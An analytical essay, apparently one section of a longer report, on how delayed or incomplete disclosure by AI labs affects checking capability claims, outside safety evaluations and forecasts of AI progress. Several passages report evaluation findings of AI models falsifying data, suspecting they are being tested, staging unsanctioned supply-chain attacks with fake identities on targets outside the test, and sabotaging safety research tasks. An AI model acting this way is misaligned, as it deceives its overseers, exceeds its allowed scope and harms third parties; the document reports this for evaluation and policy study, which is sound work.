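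Novelty is harder to establish in biology, where a computer can't verify the result. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents working with its new molecular biology lab had made their first discovery. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before and called it "reminiscent" of the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

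Biologists raised two objections. In one, Lucas Harrington wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed his post. On this view, Anthropic may have described the pattern accurately but still claimed too much, because it hadn't established a function. CRISPR repeats, for example, became famous because of what researchers later learned to do with them.

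The other objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had already found the same pattern. He had often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

Both sides could be right about priority. If Mestre's team hadn't published the pattern, they could have known about it even though it was missing from every catalogue. Dated drafts or data could establish who found it first, and Anthropic's logs might show whether any of Mestre's material had reached the agents. Answering Harrington would require laboratory experiments. Until then, the evidence supports the more modest claim that the agents narrowed about 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying. MIT Technology Review considered this legitimate scientific work and thought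 it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could do it.

### The problems a model failed to solve

Terence Tao was wary of the 2025 Olympiad claims. He imagined a team leader who quietly withdraws the team from the contest if none of the students finds a good solution, so that nobody would record the failure. A lab that tests a model in private can also leave its failures unreported, and it can choose which problems to announce.

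OpenAI's October release is the best case so far because the company reported how many problems it had tried. It got 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, which suggests a success rate of roughly 9%. The real rate is lower if some problems produced several families, and higher if some families answered several problems.

Leech and colleagues contrast this rate with the 45% they attribute to an earlier announcement. The two figures don't show a decline, since the later problems may have been much harder. No one can compare the rates unless OpenAI publishes the full list of problems, including the failures.

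Willison noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts it made to get the ten August results. Without that number, readers can't work out the success rate or the full cost of the search. OpenAI estimated the cost at $2,000 in tokens, or $200 per solution. If the model had also failed on ten problems for every one it solved, and each failure had cost as much as a success, the whole search would have cost about $22,000. That would still be very cheap for ten important theorems, but a university planning to use the model would need to budget for the larger amount.

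The number of attempts at each problem matters as well. A model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on any one try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The failed tries cost only money if a computer can recognise a correct proof, but if a person has to read all 100, the model may not be worth using.

Choosing the problem can be a large part of the achievement. One of the August results proved the existence of non-sofic groups, algebraic objects that mathematicians had sought for years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer as saying that two models already available to the public, Sol and Fable, had since proved the same thing in ordinary chats. The people using those models had the advantage of knowing that a proof was within reach. Still, the theorem was weaker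 evidence of a leap in ability than it first seemed, because nobody had known what the older models could do if asked.

### How far to trust an early claim

A Lean proof whose formal statement matches the announced result can be believed on the day it appears. It is reasonable to wait a little before believing an ordinary written proof, since experts found errors in OpenAI's written proofs within a day in October and within a week in February. Claims of novelty have to be checked by specialists who know the earlier work, and they often respond within days if the lab gives them something specific to examine.

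An announced benchmark score is best treated as a measurement of one version of a model in one test harness. It can be good evidence that a model can perform that well, which may be all that a forecaster or a security official wants to know. A customer should expect less from the released product until someone has tested it under ordinary conditions. Claims about how regularly a model succeeds, or how little help it had, have the weakest support because labs usually publish the failed attempts and the prompts last, if at all.

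## How delay affects safety evaluation by outsiders

Safety evaluators try to find out what harm a model could do, either when a malicious user exploits it or when it acts on its own. Outside the labs, evaluators include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private groups such as Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Timing matters more to them than to most readers of a launch post, because a danger they find after release may already have caused harm.

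Critics of delay often mix up three problems. A lab can publish its safety documents late, give evaluators access to the model late, or publish on time but leave out what evaluators need. Faster publication solves only the first problem.

### What an evaluator needs

| What the evaluator needs | What she can't do without it | Would a system card on launch day supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Run her own tests | No |
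| The identity of the tested version | Apply the lab's results to the model people use | Only if the card names the version |
| The test settings | Repeat the lab's test, or compare its score with another | Only if the card describes them fully |
| The lab's raw results | Find grading errors, or tell refusals from failures | Only if the lab publishes them too |
| Time before release | Finish her tests while the lab can still change its plans | No |

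Late access to a model is a problem even when the lab publishes everything else immediately. For example, evaluators could not use OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to test whether the model behind it could break into computer networks.

Public access is also often too limited for safety evaluation. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may only mean that the refusals worked. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI therefore tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

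Raw results can show outsiders when refusals have lowered a model's test score. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The model scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, and OpenAI took the cautious view. If it had published only the 63%, outsiders would have needed the individual answers to see how much the refusals mattered.

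Evaluators also need to know which version a lab or another tester used. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10, according to yellow.com's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This difference could easily be luck, since two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, so it probably was more capable. Someone who knew only the model's name couldn't tell which results applied to the version in use.

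Test settings can affect results as much as the model version does. AISI has found that letting an AI agent use more computing than usual changes both its measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

### Prompt cards that leave out too much

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences with the third author. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

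Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part, but no report came close to 16 on any single test. Google's best-documented tests met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to them, and Anthropic's best met 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The labs could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. All three reports failed the other seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have changed the lab's conclusion.

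A missing detail can hide a change in risk, as in the o3 report. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI published its report on the day it released o3, so publishing sooner wouldn't have helped. OpenAI could have warned readers about the easier format, although SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

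Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

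These figures are more than a year old and involve some judgement. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so other labs' reports were probably worse. They had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

A more recent review found that a detailed system card doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a study by the Norwegian research institute's AI security centre. The researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models.

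Simula concluded that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on in-house testing software or proprietary methods, which Anthropic could in principle publish. Others needed very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers, so better documentation alone wouldn't make them reproducible. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Simula thought Anthropic did better than both at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing when test questions had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

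Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but Simula thought a reassuring headline obscured it. Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of taste, and evaluators who read the whole card could still see the finding.

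Simula also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An evaluator who tested the public version might conclude that the model was weaker than it was. By the time Simula published its summary, nobody could run such a test because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

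### Cards that cover a different version

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a system card that seemed to show it doing worse than the preview version on many tests. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had mostly tested something other than the released model. His best evidence came from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon wrote that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon explained that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more and more system cards, and that the tests were mainly meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous.

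That explanation makes the problem worse, because OpenAI had tested a weaker version than the one it released. If a stronger model passes a safety test, people can reasonably assume that a weaker one would too, but the weaker version's low scores couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in the released product.

Roon had confirmed the problem only for some of the tests, but Mowshowitz wrote that the public had no proper system card for o1 apart from the outside testers' reports. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

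The outside tests also had gaps. METR, a research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, found that o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. It estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it couldn't easily fix those errors. AISI and its US counterpart had also tested o1 before release, but they didn't publish their joint evaluation until 18 December, 13 days after the launch.

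A similar dispute began in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained about this in a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"). Pro beat the best models from Anthropic and Google on four of the five benchmarks they compared, but they could find no public safety results for it.

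They had discovered the problem by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 mistakenly running GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The scores were surprisingly high, and OpenAI had published no card for that model either. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest available model for some biology tasks for about two months.

The post was corrected after readers commented. Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several attempts and chooses the best, and OpenAI had released such versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro. One commenter thought OpenAI reasoned that a model that is safe to release must also be safe with extra software, since a malicious user could add similar software. OpenAI didn't reply under the post.

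This reasoning works only if OpenAI tests the basic model with software at least as powerful as its own. OpenAI had also made an exception before, when it tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because running attempts in parallel could raise the scores and the basic model was already near a danger threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same testing. The post's title is still too strong, because OpenAI had published safety results for what was probably the same underlying model, though not for the strongest way of running it.

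Mahajan and a co-author thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters still applied. They proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation should be ready to run standard safety tests whenever a lab releases a model without a proper card. This could make up for missing documents at fairly low cost, but the team could only test the model after its release and with its filters on.

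### GPT-6 Astra's first 89 days

AISI published the results of its hardest network test on GPT-6 Astra 89 days after the model came out, but much of the independent safety evidence had appeared earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI warns that Astra may reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Before release |
| By 3 September | AISI, Apollo and several security and biosecurity groups test the model privately | Before release |
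| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra has reached the Critical level | −2 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra and a system card that summarises the outside tests | 0 |
| 22 September | OpenAI corrects Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up incorrectly | 19 |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its full report on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks | 25 |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the results of its hardest network test | 89 |

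The first outside results came out on launch day, but some were tentative. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, with fast access and visible reasoning on only two of them. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning included suspicions of being tested in 41% of samples at one high-effort setting and 51% at the maximum setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's safety. More time might have allowed Apollo to design tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

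AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. It put Astra in simulations of a difficult cybersecurity test that seemed to have internet access by mistake. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into an outside project and created fake identities to win the trust of the project's developers. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

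AISI's later report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), found that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI left this comparison out of its summary of AISI's findings in the system card, whose overview described Astra as better aligned than Sol. Both comparisons could be true, because OpenAI's own tests measured other kinds of behaviour. But for 25 days, the public had only the favourable one. If AISI already had its comparison on 3 September, OpenAI could have included it in a single sentence.

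Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, more than double the 12% in the system card. The two figures may cover different sets of simulations, so the later one isn't necessarily a correction.

The December test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and that nobody had planted a way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

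AISI's December result added to what outsiders knew in September. Irregular, a security company, had tested Astra on real software and hardware before its release. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI's own experts had meanwhile watched Astra develop working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, which helped persuade the company to rate it Critical. AISI's result gave that rating independent support.

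OpenAI was not necessarily responsible for the 89-day lag. AISI had been building harder networks since April because models were beating the old ones, and more openness from OpenAI would not have let AISI run tests on the new networks before they existed. The lag was also much shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been out for 14 days.

### Does private testing make late reports harmless?

A lab might argue that the date of a public report has little to do with safety, because people are protected by experts testing the model before release and the lab acting on what they find.

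Good evidence supports part of this. After early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. On 1 September, it disclosed that it had later delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. Private testers can also get better access than the public. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of Astra without its usual biological refusals, and four firms that tried to get around the safeguards could see which layer had blocked each attempt.

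But OpenAI's account attributes the delay to its own tests and doesn't show that an outside evaluator changed the company's plans. When OpenAI released Astra, AISI hadn't had time to finish testing how well people could monitor the model while it worked as an agent. AISI was also still investigating whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were simulated. If so, the supply-chain results would be much less worrying.

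Private testing also does little for people who make their own safety decisions, such as a company deciding whether to let Astra work on its computers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI published the Zero Energy result. The centre had advised AISI on its harder networks, so it may have known the result sooner, but most of the organisations had to wait for the announcement.

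Showing that a delay changed a safety decision would take more evidence than this. It would require knowing what the decision-maker knew at the time, when the missing evidence existed or could have been produced, and what they would have done with it. The most convincing case would be one where a lab had set a condition in advance. Suppose OpenAI had promised in August to offer Astra only to vetted companies if an outside body found that it could take over a well-defended network without help. If AISI could have run its test before the launch but didn't get access in time, the December result would show that the delay had led to a wider release than OpenAI intended.

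None of the cases above has such a record. The o1 card is the most worrying because OpenAI presented results from a weaker version of the model as evidence about the released one. Even so, nobody has shown that OpenAI would have held o1 back if the card had been accurate. The three reports that Reed and colleagues studied didn't state clearly what evidence would have changed the labs' conclusions. Unless labs write this down before testing, outsiders will rarely be able to prove that late evidence made a difference, and labs will struggle as much to prove otherwise.

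## How delay affects forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts are easier to study than safety decisions because forecasters write down numbers and dates that anyone can later compare with what happened. Forecasters use labs' capability claims in three main ways.

Some forecasters treat each new model as a dated point on a trend. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, does this with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) added three newly tested models and shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered his bar for an AI that could replace a lab's programmers. Together, these changes moved his median date for such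 an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Forecasters also need capability claims to decide whether a prediction came true. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Finally, a claim about an unreleased model is a clue to what labs have but the public can't use.

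### Three distortions

A forecaster who dates a capability by its public release will underestimate how advanced the frontier is. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that METR's chart places each model at its release date. If labs hold every model for three months before release, every point on the chart is three months late.

A constant delay doesn't change the slope of the trend, so the estimated doubling time is still correct, but a changing delay distorts it. Suppose labs held models for one month before release at the start of a year and for three months at the end. The chart would show 12 months of progress spread over 14, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.2. This could easily happen if labs start spending more time on safety work before each release.

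Testing adds to the delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, 31 days after Anthropic announced the model.

Accepting an unchecked score makes the frontier look too high. A forecaster who plotted o3's announced FrontierMath score in December 2024 would have used a figure more than twice what Epoch AI later measured for the released model. Late data can also change how accurate past forecasts appear. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of very rapid progress. By July, with more data, they had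 raised the estimate to about 75%.

The last distortion comes from hearing only about successes, which makes a model seem more reliable than it is. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that in METR's tests Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. If Anthropic had published only a list of solved tasks, a reader might have thought the model could reliably solve 74% of the 19 tasks instead of 21%.

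### How much a hidden lead matters

METR's latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a lab is *d* months ahead, meaning that its best internal model is as good as the best public model will be *d* months from now. The public figure then understates the lab's horizon by a factor of:

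2^(*d*/3.6)

In November, the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The table applies the formula to that figure.

| Hidden lead | Factor | Horizon of the internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.21 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.78 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.17 | 86 hours |

The calculation assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones and that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. It also assumes that METR would test both models on similar tasks with equally good harnesses. If progress is speeding up inside the lab, the table understates the gap.

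The doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the November figure is equally robust, the factor for a six-month lead is between 2.9 and 3.6.

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than four months of progress at the current rate, so a forecaster may be more wrong about the public models than about the hidden lead. The same error would affect both public and unreleased models, though, so it would largely cancel out when comparing them.

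Doubling the horizon is also a bigger step at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship is close to what METR assumes, which is reassuring for estimates of today's much longer horizons.

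### How long the lead lasts

In July 2025, when OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's Noam Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

Brown added that this result was an exception. It came from recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. The company didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, but its early announcement let outsiders learn about the ability almost as soon as its own staff did. A forecaster who dates capabilities by announcement will therefore miss less progress than one who waits for release.

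Some leads are much shorter. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models that included unnamed internal ones, and forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared those with public models that appeared on the same dates. The difference was 1.6 to 1.7 points on a capability index that was rising by 29 points a year, or about three weeks of progress. That would make the public horizon too low by only 12%. The comparison probably gives a low estimate, though, because dprkay thought these were different checkpoints of the same underlying models.

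OpenAI's mathematics model may have had a longer lead over public models. If no public model matched it until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, 70 days after the Navier–Stokes claim, its lead was at least 2.3 months. The factor would be about 1.6 if a lead in mathematics carries over to software.

A forecast that starts from the latest public result can be inaccurate if a lab has made progress it hasn't disclosed. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest that METR had measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Five weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, at about 12 hours. Anthropic was probably already testing that model when Cotra made her forecast, so its staff could have started from a more up-to-date figure.

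Cotra, who had since joined METR, decided in March that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. But the new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks had become harder by then, but promptly published data may have led her to revise too far.

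### Four years of pretraining loss, published at once

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that it had previously kept to itself. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss is:

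−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity, the other common way to state the result, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it would be 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained the decision to publish in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post on the company's website. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more.

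METR plotted the figures two days later for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. The faster rate would cut perplexity by about 14% a year, compared with 2% before.

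Outsiders learned of the acceleration about nine months after it showed up in released models. OpenAI must have known even earlier, because METR's chart uses release dates and a lab can measure a model's loss before training ends.

The record helps settle whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as evidence at last from a lab that publishes little about its methods. But for most of the period it covers, the record would have suggested that pretraining had plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve with GPT-5.3 and improved further with an unreleased model. Someone who saw the record in December 2025 might well have forecast slower progress than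 followed.

The delay may also have hidden less than METR's chart suggests. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the jump fits what people already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research producing results at once. On this view, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and forecasters shouldn't expect the steep rise to continue. The published figures can't rule this out, because nine months is a short time to judge a new trend.

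Loss is only a partial guide to ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that downloadable models with the same loss still improved, at about half the rate of the best downloadable models overall. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has noted that two broader capability indices didn't show the break that appeared in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

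The measure is still useful for predicting unreleased models. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The post by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included the company's own loss curve and appeared 12 days after OpenAI published its record.

### Does inside information improve forecasts?

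Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how disclosure delays affect forecasts of AI progress. A researcher could run one by giving half of a forecasting panel confidential data from a lab, asking everyone the same questions and comparing the two groups' scores a year later.

The closest evidence is a before-and-after case from the AI Futures Project. Its August forecasts, published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had barely changed from the previous ones. On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

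Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would outperform a lab's whole human research staff before 2029. All the forecasters now expected this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and they named METR's report as their biggest single reason.

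This shows that inside information can change forecasts a great deal, but it's too early to know whether it made these forecasts more accurate. The forecasters also had to take much of the report on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely.

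*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration described in the report was already visible in public data, because Anthropic's public models had started improving about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's models had sped up similarly a year earlier, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents. Anthropic might have made the same change later. If so, the forecasters gave too much weight to METR's view of the cause.

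Internal data can also make forecasts more cautious. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how well AI handles their staff's real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with extrapolations from METR's benchmark, using the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some difference is expected, since METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. But the internal figures matter more to a forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate research.

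In his review, Todd checked forecasts from people with different amounts of inside knowledge against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

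The leaders' success may have come partly from what they saw inside their companies. But they also had a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and progress in this period was fast, so Todd's comparison can't separate these two explanations.

### Why forecasts of mathematics were so wrong

Most forecasts made before 2026 greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics, but disclosure lags explain little of the error. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI's Lean-checked proof for Navier–Stokes came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Labs were months ahead of the public, so even perfect disclosure in 2024 couldn't have corrected an error that large.

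Todd had given AI a 7% chance by December 2027. He thinks he was wrong partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He also underestimated early gains on benchmarks. Scores usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He could have avoided both errors with the information he had.

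Disclosure matters more for questions that resolve within a few months. Forecasters learned from OpenAI's August announcement of ten solved problems that an unreleased model could already do important research. Anyone forecasting a Millennium Prize proof by Christmas should have raised their estimate sharply that day, without waiting for the model's release.

### What an unchecked claim is worth

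The August proofs were released at the same time as the claim. Defenders of early announcements would say that forecasters benefit even from claims they can't check, as long as they give those claims less weight.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a model with some ability. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it will say so this month. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance of an announcement, perhaps because the lab misread a test. By Bayes' rule, once the lab makes the claim, the probability that it's true is:

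(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

If the lab says nothing, the same rule gives 9%. For a lab that makes false claims 40% of the time when it lacks the ability, the rule gives 46% after a claim and 13% after silence.

The Brier score measures how much this helps. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the lab has the ability and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The table gives the expected score for three ways of treating an announcement. In the second and third rows, the forecaster also lowers the estimate if the lab announces nothing.

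| Response to a claim | Lab with a 10% false-claim rate | Lab with a 40% false-claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and stay at 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Discount it using Bayes' rule | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Treat it as certain | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Discounting unverified claims works best for both labs, so the defenders are right that these claims have value. Believing them fully is nearly as good when the lab is careful, but much worse than ignoring them when the lab isn't.

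It is hard to know which kind of lab made the claim. Forecasters can only estimate the false-claim rate from earlier announcements that someone eventually checked, so even those willing to use unverified claims need labs to publish the evidence later. Todd's discount for company leaders has a similar weakness, because it is based on 18 months of rapid progress and might be far too generous to them if progress slowed.

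### Telling forecasters about automated research

Forecasters now most want to know how much AI is speeding up research inside the labs, which outsiders can't measure. In August, the AI Futures Project's preferred input was how much AI speeds up labs' own software engineers.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, have proposed that labs publish this kind of information so that outside experts can "model, project, and publish" on the trends. Their article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, first appeared on the newsletter Noahpinion. It covers five categories:

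- the science of general AI progress
- AI's ability to do specific research tasks
- each company's progress towards automating its research
- how companies manage the risks, and any incidents
- the documents that describe how a model should behave

They want most of this made public and the most sensitive details shared only with the US government. For the first three categories, which matter most to forecasters, they recommend voluntary disclosure and industry norms instead of legal requirements.

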